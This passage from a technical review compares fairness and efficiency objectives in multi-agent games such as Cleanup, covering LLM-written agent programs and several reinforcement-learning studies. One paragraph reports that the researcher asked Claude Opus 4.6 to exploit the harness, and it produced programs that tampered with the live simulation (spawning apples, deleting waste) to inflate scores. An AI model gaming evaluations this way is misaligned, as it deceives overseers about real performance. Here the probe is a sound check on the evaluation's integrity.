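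With Gemini, switching from the efficiency objective to the minimum-reward objective raised the average lowest return from −211 to 290, while the average U fell from 3.20 to 3.16, or about 1 per cent. The worst-off agent gained about 500 points, and the group as a whole lost about 40. The group's loss may not be real, because the ranges of U overlap. U was 3.15 and 3.25 in the efficiency runs, and 3.13 and 3.19 in the minimum-reward runs.

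With Sonnet, the average U fell 18 per cent, from 3.12 to 2.57. Gallego attributes this to Sonnet's greater difficulty in turning hints about coordination into working code. But the rotation program in one run lost only about 6 per cent compared with the efficiency average, while the synchronised program in the other lost about 29 per cent. Most of the measured loss therefore comes from the mechanism chosen in one run. The Gemini runs come close to the theoretical loss of zero.

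Gathering had no such trade-off. Nobody has to do unpaid work in that game, and programs optimised for efficiency divided the orchard into territories. With both program writers, average equality was at least 0.96, and the worst-off of the four agents earned nearly 600. Gallego concludes that fairness needs a deliberate mechanism when some agents must give up reward for the rest, but arises without one when all agents face the same situation. This seems likely, but he tested only one game of each kind.

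### Where the idea of taking turns came from

The coding agent wrote an explicit fairness mechanism into the set-up in all four minimum-reward runs and in none of the four efficiency runs. If the objective made no difference, four mechanisms spread at random over eight runs would all fall in the minimum-reward runs only once in 70 times. This is the best-supported finding about the effect of the objective.

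Gallego stresses that the coding agent's instructions never mentioned rotation. The instructions were worded identically for both objectives, and suggested assigning roles and explaining that cleaning is a public good. He infers that the coding agent learned from the scores that rotation raises the minimum.

That inference goes further than the evidence. The coding agent's instructions also described the minimum-reward objective as "Rawlsian welfare" and a just policy as one that helps the worst-off. Claude Opus 4.6 could have learned from its training that taking turns is a common way to share a burden fairly. Either way, the idea was largely not the program writers' own. Gemini used almost exactly the formula it was given, although it improved the spacing.

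All these runs used the same coding agent, which Gallego lists as the study's main limitation. Another model might have proposed different mechanisms or found none.

In one minimum-reward run with Gemini, the coding agent raised the number of test episodes from five to eight and then to twelve because the same settings kept producing very different scores. A system that keeps whatever beats its record will tend to keep lucky results, so Gallego also averaged the minimum reward over all the drafts in each round, including those the system didn't select. These averages reached about 200 to 275, which suggests that luck explains only a small part of the improvement.

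High scores could also come from cheating. The programs receive the live game as an input, and the safety checks don't stop them from changing it. In March, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit this. One resulting program made apples appear on every step, which raised an agent's return from 17 to 999. Another removed all the waste without cleaning. Either kind of program could easily produce a high minimum reward. Gallego inspected the final set-ups from his twelve main runs in May and found no such tricks.

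### Gemma's starting program and its recovery

Gallego's trial with the much smaller Gemma 4 26B used no minimum-reward objective, but the starting program still had every agent fire the cleaning beam on every step, which gave a U of −10.

An agent that does this never moves or turns. It can clear at most the few cells in front of it, and after that it fires at clean water or bare ground until new waste appears there. A simple rule such as "if there is waste anywhere, fire" would have this effect. The agents in Sonnet's collapsed run fired less than a third as often and had time to move around. Both groups cleaned without eating, but Gemma's program looks like a simple coding error, while Sonnet's could have been a cleaning plan that never ended.

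The coding agent then worked on Gemma's set-up, once for each objective. When it aimed to maximise efficiency (U), which measures total reward, it reached 0.87 and the worst-off agent received −371. Aiming for the minimum reward instead nearly doubled U to 1.71, raised the worst-off agent's reward to 137, and gave an equality of 0.94.

The second program scores higher than the first even on the efficiency objective. The fault therefore lies in the search, which missed a better program, and not in the objective. In the efficiency run, the coding agent settled on worked examples with fixed cleaning roles. Gemma could follow these, but they limited what the group could earn. In the minimum-reward run, the coding agent had to find a way to share the cleaning, and it settled on rotating duties and a rule that gives each agent its own apples. Both changes also helped the group as a whole.

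Gallego suggests that for weaker models, optimising for fairness may produce higher total reward than optimising for total reward directly. He adds that this reversal does not occur with the larger models. That is true of his own system, but not of GEPA, where Gemini's average U was 1.76 under the minimum-reward objective and 1.34 under efficiency. Sonnet's results with GEPA are mixed, since the same objective produced both its best program and the collapsed one. The Gemma comparison uses only one run per objective, and two runs with identical settings can differ by more than the gap between 0.87 and 1.71.

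## Experiments that show the metrics to the program writer

In the standard set-up, the program writer sees the social metrics of its last draft before revising the program. The case for showing them comes from Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (March 2026), which compared program writers that saw the metrics with ones that saw only the average reward.

### The comparison

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote programs for Cleanup and Gathering. In every run, the model wrote a first draft and revised it three times. Gallego made three runs for each combination of model, game and type of feedback.

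Before each revision, the program writer received its current program and the average reward per agent from earlier drafts. It received no other results in one condition, but in the other it also received the efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace scores of those drafts, with a short definition of each. The objective in both conditions was high reward per agent, so the metrics only added information.

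Only three of the four metrics added anything, because efficiency for ten agents and 1,000 steps is just the average return divided by 100.

The table shows the average efficiency on Cleanup. The last column comes from the May study, in which Gallego used the set-up with metrics as his unmodified starting point.

| Program writer | Average reward only | With metrics | With metrics, May |
|---|---|---|---|
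| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 1.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | 0.86 |

In March, showing the program writer the metrics raised efficiency by 0.96 for Gemini and 0.23 for Sonnet. Equality and sustainability were no lower with the metrics. On Gathering, the two conditions scored nearly the same.

The May figures make the gain on Cleanup less certain. Gemini's average with the metrics fell by 0.82, almost as much as the metrics had seemed to add, and its best May result, 2.70, was below the March average. Sonnet's average fell by 0.51, to less than it had scored in March without the metrics. The May study scored programs on separate starting conditions, which may explain part of the drop, but with only three runs per condition, chance could also have had a large effect. The evidence that the metrics help is moderate for Gemini and weak for Sonnet.

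Showing the equality metric to the program writers did not make their groups equal. In May, the unmodified set-up produced an average equality of 0.17 with Gemini and −0.02 with Sonnet.

### One reward value for two opposite errors

Gallego explains the gain by what he calls feedback aliasing. Too little cleaning and too much cleaning can produce the same average reward, so a program writer given only that average has no basis for choosing whether to add or remove cleaners.

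Suppose we change the ten-agent example slightly, so that apple growth falls linearly with waste, as in Hughes and colleagues' game, and one permanent cleaner can't keep up. Growth then falls steadily from 2.67 apples a step to zero over the episode. The nine eaters share 1,333 apples, or 148 each, and the cleaner loses 200. The average return is 113.

With six permanent cleaners, the river stays clean and each of the four eaters picks 600 apples, while each cleaner has a return of −200. The average return is 120.

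| Permanent cleaners | Average return | Equality | Sustainability | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 113 | 0.72 | 333 | More cleaners |
| Six | 120 | −0.60 | 500 | Fewer cleaners |

Sustainability here is averaged over the agents that eat. It is lower with one cleaner because most apples grow early in the episode. Equality is lower with six cleaners because many agents lose reward while a few collect a lot. Both differences match Gallego's account, in which low sustainability indicates too little cleaning and low equality indicates too much.

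The program writer may be able to tell from its own code that it assigned six cleaners, but not whether six is too many. Without the metrics, it can find out by trying another number. If it tries seven, the average return falls to 40, and it can then try five, which gives 200. In this case, the ambiguity uses up one of its three revisions.

The metrics can also lead the program writer to make a correction when none is needed. The best fixed arrangement in the ten-agent example has three cleaners and an equality of only 0.52. If the program writer took this low equality as a sign of over-cleaning and removed one cleaner, the harvest would end and the average return would fall from 340 to −40.

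Aliasing may also explain the near-tie in Gathering. A program writer doesn't have to balance two jobs in that game. Fighting takes time but subtracts no reward, and the group usually collects more apples when agents fight less, so the average reward already guides the writer toward better programs.

### The metrics when every agent cleans

The rule that over-cleaning lowers equality holds only if some agents still eat. When everyone in the ten-agent example cleans, the program writer would see an average return of −200, an efficiency of −2.0, perfect equality of 1.00, peace of 10 and, in some software, a sustainability of 0. Under Gallego's rule, the perfect equality would be evidence against over-cleaning, and a sustainability of 0 would suggest too little cleaning. A program writer that followed the rule would try to increase cleaning.

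The negative efficiency is what reveals the failure. Only the two beams subtract reward, and a peace of 10 means that no penalty beam hit anyone. An equality of 1.00 then means that all ten agents lost about the same amount. The code would show whether they all fired the cleaning beam far more often than they picked apples, or all fired penalty beams that missed.

The peace metric is useful here because fighting can produce the same total. About 39 hits with the penalty beam would also take 2,000 points from a group, but they would lower peace to about 9.0.

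The definitions in the feedback make this reasoning harder. They describe efficiency as the "collective apple collection rate", which could never be negative. The metric is actually apples picked per step minus the losses from firing beams and being hit. Reporting apples picked and cleaning shots fired separately would show the problem at once. In the example, these numbers would be 0 and 2,000.

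The metrics don't always help a group recover from this state. In the May study, Gemma 4 26B wrote its starting program in the unmodified set-up, which includes the metrics, and every agent still finished at −1,000. Gemma may have misread the perfect equality, or it may have been unable to write a better program. The second explanation is plausible because its starting program for Gathering also failed, with faulty calls to the pathfinding functions. Sonnet's collapsed run, which probably had the same feedback, did not recover either.

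### How the programs differed

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares code from representative runs with and without the metrics. On Cleanup, the program written with metrics assigns more agents to clean as waste builds up. The program written without them gives four agents their own fixed thresholds and never has the other six clean.

| Agent | Starts cleaning when waste exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% of the river |
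| 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 6 | 45% |
| All others | Never |

If apples stop growing at 40 per cent waste, as in the 2018 game, agents 1 and 6 start cleaning only after growth has stopped. For most of the episode, the group would depend on agents 0 and 5 to clean. If those two kept waste between 15 and 20 per cent, and growth fell linearly with waste as in the 2018 game, apples would grow at about 50 to 63 per cent of the maximum rate.

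If a program ties the number of cleaners to the waste level, its writer does not have to guess that number in advance. The program adds cleaners when waste rises and sends some back to the orchard when it falls. It thus corrects the number during the episode, whereas the program writer would otherwise have to correct it between drafts. This works only if the cleaners hit the waste, because if they keep missing, the waste level stays high and the program keeps adding cleaners.

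The two programs also aim differently. The one written with the metrics searches nearby positions for the place and direction from which one shot would remove the most waste, then moves the agent there. The other turns the agent to the best direction from wherever it is standing. Removing three patches with one shot takes a third as many shots as removing them one at a time.

Gallego credits both differences for the better results. It is easy to see how the metrics could have affected the number of cleaners, but not how they could have improved aiming, because none of the four measures how much waste a shot removes. The better aiming may have arisen by chance in the run he chose to print.

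In Gathering, the program written with the metrics gives each agent the part of the orchard it can reach before any other agent, and no agent shoots. The program written without them divides the map into vertical strips but also has rules for shooting nearby agents, chasing those already hit once, and fleeing. Since all ten agents run the same program, they fight copies of themselves. A program writer that saw only the average reward had no direct sign of this fighting, which a low peace score would have revealed.

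### Numbers or hints

The program writers that saw the metrics also read definitions that the others did not. One definition covers whether resources last over the episode, and another excludes use of the cleaning beam from what counts as aggression. A model could take both as hints to clean more, even if the numbers beside them were wrong. Gallego did not test the definitions without the numbers, or each metric separately, so his results don't show which part of the feedback helped.

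Studies of other tasks generally support giving the model more than a score. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) had one language model judge the work of another and suggest changes. On a test of drawing charts with code, the result fell from 59.85 to 54.30 when the judge passed on only its numerical score. In *JET* (2026), programs that a language model revised using diagnostics earned an average reward of 0.687 on new tasks, compared with 0.661 for programs revised using scores alone.

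*Evo-Harness* (2026) reports that error messages and test output helped on one benchmark but not on another. They raised the score on CL-Bench to 34.02, compared with 29.86 when the system was told only whether it had succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, where models repair bugs in real software, the score was 67.00 with these details and 67.33 without them.

*ConflictGuide* (2026) argues that detailed feedback matters most when progress depends on balancing competing behaviours whose separate effects a single score hides. Its method therefore measures these effects separately and passes the results to the model that revises the program. Cleanup might benefit from such feedback more than most tasks because agents must balance cleaning and eating, but the four social metrics measure neither behaviour directly.

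### The fairness alerts

In its best minimum-reward run in May, with Gemini as the program writer, the coding agent added two messages to the feedback, both about the lowest return. Gallego prints the code for both messages.

A "fairness alert" appears when the lowest return is negative. It contains the lowest and average returns, the statement that "cleaning duties are NOT shared equitably", and instructions for the program writer to rotate the cleaning by time and never assign permanent cleaners. If the lowest return is not negative but is less than half the average, a milder "fairness warning" appears, with a note that the burden may be unequal and a request for all agents to take turns.

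The next table applies these rules to groups from the ten-agent example, with the original sharp step at three cleaners.

| Group | Lowest return | Average return | Message | Is unequal sharing the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed cleaners | −200 | 340 | Alert | Yes |
| Five agents share the cleaning, five only eat | 109 | 340 | Warning | Yes |
| Rotation, three at a time | 340 | 340 | None | No problem |
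| Rotation, two at a time | −40 | −40 | Alert | No, too few clean |
| Rotation, eight at a time | −40 | −40 | Alert | No, too many clean |
| Everyone cleans | −200 | −200 | Alert | No, too many clean |
| Nobody cleans | 0 | 0 | None | No, too few clean |

The messages work well for the failure the coding agent was trying to prevent, in which a few agents do all the cleaning. They work poorly when the whole group does badly. Rotating two cleaners and rotating eight produce the same alert with the same numbers, although the first group needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer. This is the aliasing problem again, with the lowest return in place of the average. An idle group gets no message because its lowest return is exactly 0.

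When every agent in a group cleans, the alert correctly signals a failure but gives the wrong cause. All ten agents already share the cleaning equally, and none has a distinct role. A program writer could decide that its program already follows the advice, or it could make the agents' shots more equal and leave all ten at the river.

Rotation would still solve the problem if it gave agents time off. With three cleaners at a time, the lowest return in the example rises from −200 to 340. But the rotation formula in this run's instructions doesn't set the number of cleaners, so a program can follow it with ten cleaners and still have everyone clean all the time. The useful advice for this group is therefore the number of cleaners, which is in the instructions but not in the alert.

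A careful program writer could have reached the right diagnosis by comparing the average and lowest returns in the alert. If the average agent does almost as badly as the worst-off one, unequal sharing can't be the main problem. This was the case in Sonnet's collapsed run, though that run did not have these alerts. An alert could include this comparison. If the average is well above zero and the lowest return is negative, the group should share the cleaning more evenly. If both are negative, the waste level helps to find the cause. The group needs fewer cleaners if the river is clean and apples are left uneaten, and more cleaners or better aim if the river is dirty.

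A wrong diagnosis in the feedback can make results worse. *Evo-Harness* also tested a version in which the language model judged for itself whether its attempts had worked and what to learn from them. The score on CL-Bench fell to 27.96, below the 29.54 of a system that made no changes. The fairness alerts are based on measured returns, not the model's own judgement, but their explanation of a negative return is fixed in advance, whatever the agents did.

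It isn't clear how much the alerts contributed to the good results in May. Gallego thinks that messages triggered by thresholds are the main reason results varied less between runs. However, the run with the fairness alerts also had new instructions, new ready-made functions and more test episodes, and he did not remove the alerts to see what would change. An efficiency run had a different message, an instruction to keep the program almost unchanged once efficiency reached 2.5. This could stabilise results without helping the program writer understand them.

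More feedback also had drawbacks. Of the 46 changes that the coding agent discarded, Gallego attributes four to feedback overload, in which long diagnostics for each agent led the program writer to overcorrect. Another eight failed because the instructions contained too many hints or overly restrictive examples.

Even accurate and concise metrics are reliable only if the agents follow the rules, because a program can raise its scores by tampering with the simulation.

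## Neural networks trained on a minimum-reward objective

In Gallego's experiments, the minimum reward was a score for a finished program, and the program writer's instructions explained what the score meant. A neural network that learns by trial and error has only the reward to learn from, with no explanation of what it means.

In 2019, Jiang and Lu tested the most direct version of this objective by making each agent's only reward the lowest individual reward in the group. Groups trained this way did poorly in all three of their tasks, although the objective ranked the possible outcomes sensibly in each. The study is old for this field and does not include Cleanup, but it is still the best evidence on the minimum as sole reward because the agents in all the later studies in this section also learn from something else.

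### Three tasks and six rewards

In the job scheduling task, four agents share one resource on a 5 × 5 grid. The resource stays in one cell for the whole 1,000-step episode. Only one agent can stand there at a time, and that agent receives a reward of 1 per step.

The second task takes its name from the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. Ten agents modelled on Pac-Man look for three stationary ghosts. An agent that eats a ghost receives a reward of 1 and becomes larger and faster, which makes the next ghost easier to catch. A new ghost then appears somewhere else.

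In the manufacturing task, five agents collect gems of three types. Each agent needs its own combination of gems to make a part, and receives a reward of 1 for each part it makes. A finished product needs one part from every agent, so the slowest agent limits the group's output.

Jiang and Lu trained agents with the same learning algorithm and settings on six different rewards, with five runs each:

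- the agent's own reward
- its own reward minus penalties for being ahead of or behind others (the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues)
- the group's average
- the group's minimum
- the minimum plus 0.01 times the average
- a "fair-efficient" reward of their own design, which they combined with a special controller and called FEN

### Sharing one resource

The table shows how often the agents used the resource in job scheduling and what share of the time the least and most successful agents held it.

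| Reward | Resource in use | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 4% | 35% |
| Group average | 84% | 5% | 46% |
| Group minimum | 47% | 7% | 16% |
| Minimum plus 0.01 × average | 63% | 9% | 24% |
| FEN | 90% | 18% | 28% |

If the four agents took turns with no time lost, each would hold the resource 25 per cent of the time, which is the best possible outcome under the minimum-reward objective. Agents trained on that objective reached a minimum of only 7 per cent, while FEN's agents reached 18 per cent in the same task. A higher minimum was therefore achievable, so the low result comes from the learning process, not the objective.

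The objective improved the minimum as intended, to 7 per cent, compared with a lower figure for the selfish agents, one of which usually kept the resource to itself. But the minimum-trained agents left the resource empty more than half the time. Under this objective, an agent that isn't the worst-off gains nothing by stepping onto an empty resource. Adding a hundredth of the average reward to the objective gives that agent a small gain for doing so, and the group then used the resource 63 per cent of the time.

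The agents may also have lacked information. Jiang and Lu describe an agent's observation as the 3 × 3 square of cells around it. An agent that sees only this can't tell who has had the resource least, so it can't know when to give way.

Individual agents have little control over a group's minimum, so Jiang and Lu also trained one central network that received all four observations and chose all four actions. This network can change all four agents' behaviour at once, which removes the equilibrium problem described in the theory section. It did even worse, using the resource 12 per cent of the time, and the worst-off agent never held it.

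They blame the number of joint actions. Four agents with five moves each have 625, and the ten agents in the ghost task have nearly 10 million. But a central network trained on the average reward used the resource 61 per cent of the time with the same 625 joint actions, so training on the minimum must itself have made learning much harder.

### When success makes agents stronger

The minimum-trained agents failed most clearly in the ghost task.

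| Reward | Ghosts eaten by the group | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 84 | 1 | 22 |
| Own reward | 791 | 1 | 202 |
| Group average | 527 | 2 | 126 |
| Group minimum | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Minimum plus 0.01 × average | 441 | 1 | 103 |
| FEN | 830 | 79 | 94 |

As the theory section noted, the minimum reward stayed near 0, so these agents had almost nothing to learn from. This explains why they did no better than agents moving at random, but not why they ate less than a quarter as many ghosts. An untrained network acts more or less at random, so training seems to have made these agents worse. Random fluctuations in the reward may have pushed the networks towards repetitive movements, such as walking into a wall.

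Adding 0.01 times the average reward to the minimum-reward objective raised the total from 18 to 441, but the worst-off agent still ate only one ghost. The average term dominated training because it was the only part of the reward that changed when an agent did something useful, even though such a small weight should in theory mainly break ties. The group ended up about as unequal as one trained on the average alone.

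### When the slowest agent sets the output

A minimum-reward objective suits the manufacturing task better than an average-reward objective. One product takes 12 gems, and the episode ends when the agents have collected 700, so they can make at most 58 products, which contain 290 parts. But three of the five agents need only two gems per part, while the other two need three. If only the first three worked, and the gem types were equally common, the group could make 350 parts but no products. The average reward would be higher for this useless outcome than for the best possible one.

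Agents trained on the average reward made 9 products, while one of them made 71 parts, most of which went to waste. Agents trained on the minimum reward made 20 products, which is not really different from the 19 made by selfish agents, given the variation between runs. Adding a little of the average reward to the minimum gave 23 products, and FEN made 48.

The average objective therefore ranks outcomes badly in this task. The minimum objective ranks them well, but agents trained on it reached only about a third of the possible output.

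### How these failures differ from everyone cleaning

None of the three tasks involves unrewarded work that benefits others, so none has an equivalent of cleaning. The agents trained on the minimum reward failed by leaving ghosts uneaten and the resource unoccupied. In Sonnet's collapsed Cleanup run, by contrast, the agents were busy throughout and lost reward with every shot.

The collapsed run had a perfect equality score, but rewards were very unequal among the minimum-trained agents in the ghost task. Their coefficient of variation was 2.04, compared with 0.86 for the selfish group. The maximum for ten agents is about 3.2, when one agent has everything. An equality score would therefore have revealed this failure, unlike the collapse. In job scheduling, the minimum-trained agents had more equal rewards than the selfish ones, with a coefficient of 0.30 compared with 1.57, and the sign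 of failure is the low use of the resource.

These results support the claim that a minimum is hard to learn from. They don't show that neural networks trained on it would end up cleaning all the time in Cleanup, which Jiang and Lu did not test.

### Computing the best policy instead of learning it

The idea of adding a small share of the average to the minimum goes back to Zhang and Shah, who computed the best policy from a complete model of the task instead of using learning. Their example is a factory line on which four work cells share 20 units of a resource and the slowest cell limits the whole line. The table gives each cell's expected performance when the cells keep what they have, when a planner maximises the total, and when it maximises the minimum plus a small share of the average.

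| Cell | No sharing | Highest total | Minimum plus a little of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 117 | 251 |
| 2 | 198 | 184 | 251 |
| 3 | 216 | 291 | 251 |
| 4 | 235 | 444 | 251 |
| Total | 830 | 1,036 | 1,002 |

Compared with the policy that maximises the total, the fair policy more than doubles the lowest value and reduces the total by 3 per cent. Every cell also does better than it would without sharing. The fair policy makes some choices at random, so the four values are exactly equal on average, though not necessarily in every run.

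Zhang and Shah found such policies by treating the problem as a game. A planner chooses a policy, an opponent chooses an agent, and the planner's payoff is mainly that agent's return. Both may choose at random with fixed probabilities. The method starts with a few policies and agents and solves the game restricted to them. It then looks for a new policy that would do better against the opponent's current probabilities, and for an agent that does worse under the planner's. It adds whatever it finds and solves the game again, until it finds nothing new to add.

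When the opponent gives several agents a nonzero probability, the planner seeks a policy that maximises a weighted sum of their returns, so a gain for any of those agents counts as progress. A network trained on the minimum alone learns only from changes to the lowest return. The method's success supports the view that the objective itself is workable, as does Ju and colleagues' result that, for a planner with complete knowledge, every local maximum is also a global one.

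### The fair-efficient reward and its controller

Jiang and Lu's remedy has two parts, a different reward and a controller that switches between ready-made behaviours. Write u_i for agent i's average reward per step so far and ū for the group's average. The fair-efficient reward is

(ū / c) / (ε + |u_i / ū − 1|)

where c is the highest reward an agent can get in one step and ε is 0.1. The numerator rises with the group's success. The denominator rises with the agent's distance from the average, whether it is ahead or behind.

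In job scheduling, c is 1. If the four agents share the resource equally and never leave it empty, each averages 0.25 and has a fair-efficient reward of 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5. If they share equally but use it only half the time, the reward is 1.25. An agent that gets 20 per cent more than a group average of 0.25 has a reward of 0.25 / 0.3, or about 0.83. Unlike the minimum, each agent's fair-efficient reward changes whenever its own share or the group's output changes.

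The controller chooses one of four sub-policies every 25 steps in job scheduling and every 50 steps in the other tasks. One sub-policy learns from the agent's own reward, so it becomes good at getting the resource. The other three receive rewards for behaving in ways the controller can tell apart and for varying their actions. The controller learns from the fair-efficient reward. After training, it mostly chose the selfish sub-policy when its agent was below the group's average and one of the others when the agent was above it. In the ghost task, the other sub-policies had learned to stay away from the ghosts.

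The controller greatly improved the results. Without it, a single network trained on the fair-efficient reward used the resource 57 per cent of the time, ate 251 ghosts and made 15 products, fewer products than the minimum-trained group. With the controller, the figures rose to 90 per cent, 830 ghosts and 48 products. The agents' behaviour when they stepped aside mattered less. When Jiang and Lu replaced the three other sub-policies in the ghost task with random movement, the total stayed about the same, though the lowest agent's count fell from 79 to 66.

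FEN's group ate more ghosts than the selfish group, so fairness did not reduce the total there. The likely reason is the way agents grow. An agent reaches full size and speed after eating 22 to 28 ghosts, and further ghosts don't make it any better at catching them. A group in which all ten agents grow is faster than one in which a few large agents eat nearly everything.

The controller partly helped agents trained on the minimum reward. In job scheduling, their use of the resource rose from 47 to 62 per cent and the lowest share from 7 to 9 per cent. When the reward also included a little of the average, use rose from 63 to 71 per cent and the lowest share from 9 to 11 per cent. This makes sense if the selfish sub-policy provides the skill of reaching the resource, which agents learn badly from a minimum reward, and the minimum is needed only for learning when to use it. But FEN had the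 same controller and a lowest share of 18 per cent, so the reward still accounts for much of the gap.

The remedy might not work in Cleanup. Jiang and Lu derived their reward for tasks in which selfish agents easily use up everything available, so no single agent has much effect on the group's average. In the ten-agent example, selfish agents harvest nothing, and the harvest can end if a single cleaner stops working.

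The formula also, oddly, favours inequality when the average is negative. When everyone cleans, each agent receives −0.2 / 0.1 = −2. An agent that leaves for the orchard then differs greatly from the average, which makes the denominator large and shrinks its loss to about −0.02. The formula would therefore help the group out of the collapse, but only because it favours inequality in this case.

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raised two other objections to FEN. It assumes that all agents have equal access to resources, and it is based on the coefficient of variation, which doesn't guarantee an efficient result. They instead trained agents on generalised Gini welfare, with half the weight on the lowest return, a quarter on the second lowest and so on.

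Their network also has separate parts for skill and fairness. The first learns from the agent's own reward and suggests actions. The second receives these suggestions, along with estimates of how well neighbouring agents are doing, and learns from the group's welfare. The agent takes all its actions from the first part at the start of training and all of them from the second by the halfway point. In the ghost task, this method achieved a higher total and minimum than FEN. It also did better than the same welfare objective without the divided network. In a simulation of nine road junctions with unequal traffic, FEN's training diverged, while Zimmer and colleagues' method produced the lowest waiting times.

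### The minimum as an added reward

More recent work reports better results with the minimum reward itself. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built agents called RAWL-E that gather berries to stay alive. Four agents share a grid and can eat berries, carry them or throw them to each other. In one version, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

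A RAWL-E agent receives rewards for finding and eating berries, for throwing them to others and for surviving. It gains another 0.4 when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. The comparison agents lack this term but get 1.0 instead of 0.8 for finding and eating berries, so that RAWL-E doesn't have more reward to collect.

On the unequal plots, the RAWL-E groups did better on average:

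| Measure | Comparison agents | RAWL-E |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant. The clearest gains were in well-being, which combines an agent's health with the berries it carries and is the quantity the added reward targets.

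How the minimum enters the reward probably explains much of the contrast with Jiang and Lu's results. RAWL-E agents learn to find food from their own rewards, regardless of the minimum. The added term depends on the change in the minimum after a single action, and the agents act one at a time, so the reward is closely tied to the action. The agents can also see one another's well-being. A thrown berry immediately counts towards the receiver's well-being, so an agent doesn't have to wait until the end of an episode to learn that it helped. But Woodgate and colleagues did not train agents on the added term alone, so their results don't show how much each feature contributed.

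In Cleanup, a term like this would resemble the mixed reward from the theory section, which keeps a group from getting stuck with everyone cleaning.

### The minimum as a rule for choosing who leads

In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) studied games in which one agent, the leader, acts first and the others respond. A separate learner, the mediator, picks the leader for each round to maximize the minimum return. The agents themselves are selfish, and the minimum is not part of their rewards.

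In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and the follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and the follower gets −2. Each episode has four rounds, so with two agents, a fixed leader that always defects leaves the other with −8. If the agents alternate as leader, each ends with 2 if both defect when leading and 6 if both cooperate. Taking turns is therefore not enough to reach the higher reward, because the leaders also need a reason to cooperate.

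Because leading is an advantage, the mediator can reward fair leaders by choosing them again. It keeps a record of what each agent has earned so that it can do this. This incentive does not work in the last round, so the mediator can also transfer reward between agents at the end of the episode.

The full system achieved a higher minimum reward than fixed leaders, alternating leaders or leaders elected by the agents did. It reached the best possible minimum in both the two-player and four-player forms of a version of the game of chicken, and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. A mediator that lacked both the record and the final transfers gave erratic results. One that lacked only the transfers did better, but some leaders defected in the last round.

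Two features make learning easier here than in Jiang and Lu's experiments. First, the selfish agents learn from their own rewards. Second, the mediator learns a separate estimate of every agent's return for each possible leader, and takes the minimum only when it compares leaders. It therefore keeps information about the better-off agents, which is lost when a learner receives only the minimum.

The setting is also much simpler than Cleanup. The mediator chooses among two or four agents, and the followers' responses are fixed in advance, so no follower can refuse to do its part. A mediator in Cleanup could name three cleaners for the next 50 steps, but selfish agents would need a reason to obey.

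Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar selection rule to assign agents to separate goals. Because shorter distances are better, the rule minimises the largest distance any agent has to travel instead of maximising the smallest return. An optimiser computes the assignment during training, and each agent gets a reward for approaching its own goal. A further reward encourages the agents to travel equal distances.

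Agents trained this way scored 21 per cent higher on fairness and 7 per cent lower on efficiency than agents trained on the assignments with the shortest total distance. They were both fairer and more efficient than agents trained on random assignments. The networks never had to learn from the minimum-reward objective, because the optimiser had already turned it into an individual goal for each agent. However, the fairness score measures how evenly the agents shared the distance, not how far the worst-off agent travelled.

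### Approaching the minimum in Cleanup

The closest recent work to minimum-reward training in Cleanup uses a family of objectives called α-fairness. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, a game about overpicking a shared orchard. A single parameter, α, sets how much the objective favours agents with low returns. When α is 0, the objective is efficiency. When α is 1, it is proportional fairness, which Xu and colleagues had already tried in Cleanup. As α grows without limit, it approaches the minimum-reward objective.

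During training, the method divides each agent's contribution to the update by

(ν + V_i)^α

where V_i is the agent's expected return and ν is a small positive constant. Suppose one agent expects 10 and another 100, and ignore ν. With α = 1, the poorer agent has 10 times the weight of the richer one. With α = 1.5 it has about 32 times the weight, and with α = 5 it has 100,000 times.

Xu and colleagues compared α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values generally led to more equal outcomes in Cleanup, but at 1.5 one of their two algorithms showed sharp drops in the number of apples eaten. During tuning, performance deteriorated significantly once α exceeded 1. They argue that agents above the average lose nearly all their weight, so training depends on the worst learners, and updates become unstable if those agents explore badly or get stuck. Limiting the size of each update helped only partly.

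This fits Jiang and Lu's results and the theory of the weak signal. Learning became harder as the objective moved towards the minimum, well before reaching it.

The method also has a proof that the shared objective never falls during idealised training and that the policies approach Nash equilibria. This is a weak guarantee in Cleanup, because a group in which nobody cleans is still an equilibrium under such an objective. When cleaning carries no reward penalty, a group in which everyone cleans becomes an equilibrium only at the limit, where the objective is the plain minimum. The proof also requires positive rewards, so it does not apply to the 2026 version of Cleanup unless a designer changes the scoring.

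Agents can achieve a high minimum reward in Cleanup without being trained on it. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained agents on their own return and the group's average, with a rule for cases where the two conflict. In a four-agent Cleanup, this produced the highest minimum of the seven methods they compared, and an average close to that of agents trained on the average alone. None of the seven used the group's minimum as a reward, so the comparison doesn't show how agents trained on the minimum would have done.

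## Neural networks trained on other objectives in Cleanup

Neural networks trained to maximise the group's total reward instead of its minimum reward can also learn a wasteful division of labour in Cleanup. In the clearest recent example, most of the agents never learned to eat, although the total reward would have been higher if they had.

### Two harvesters in a group of seven

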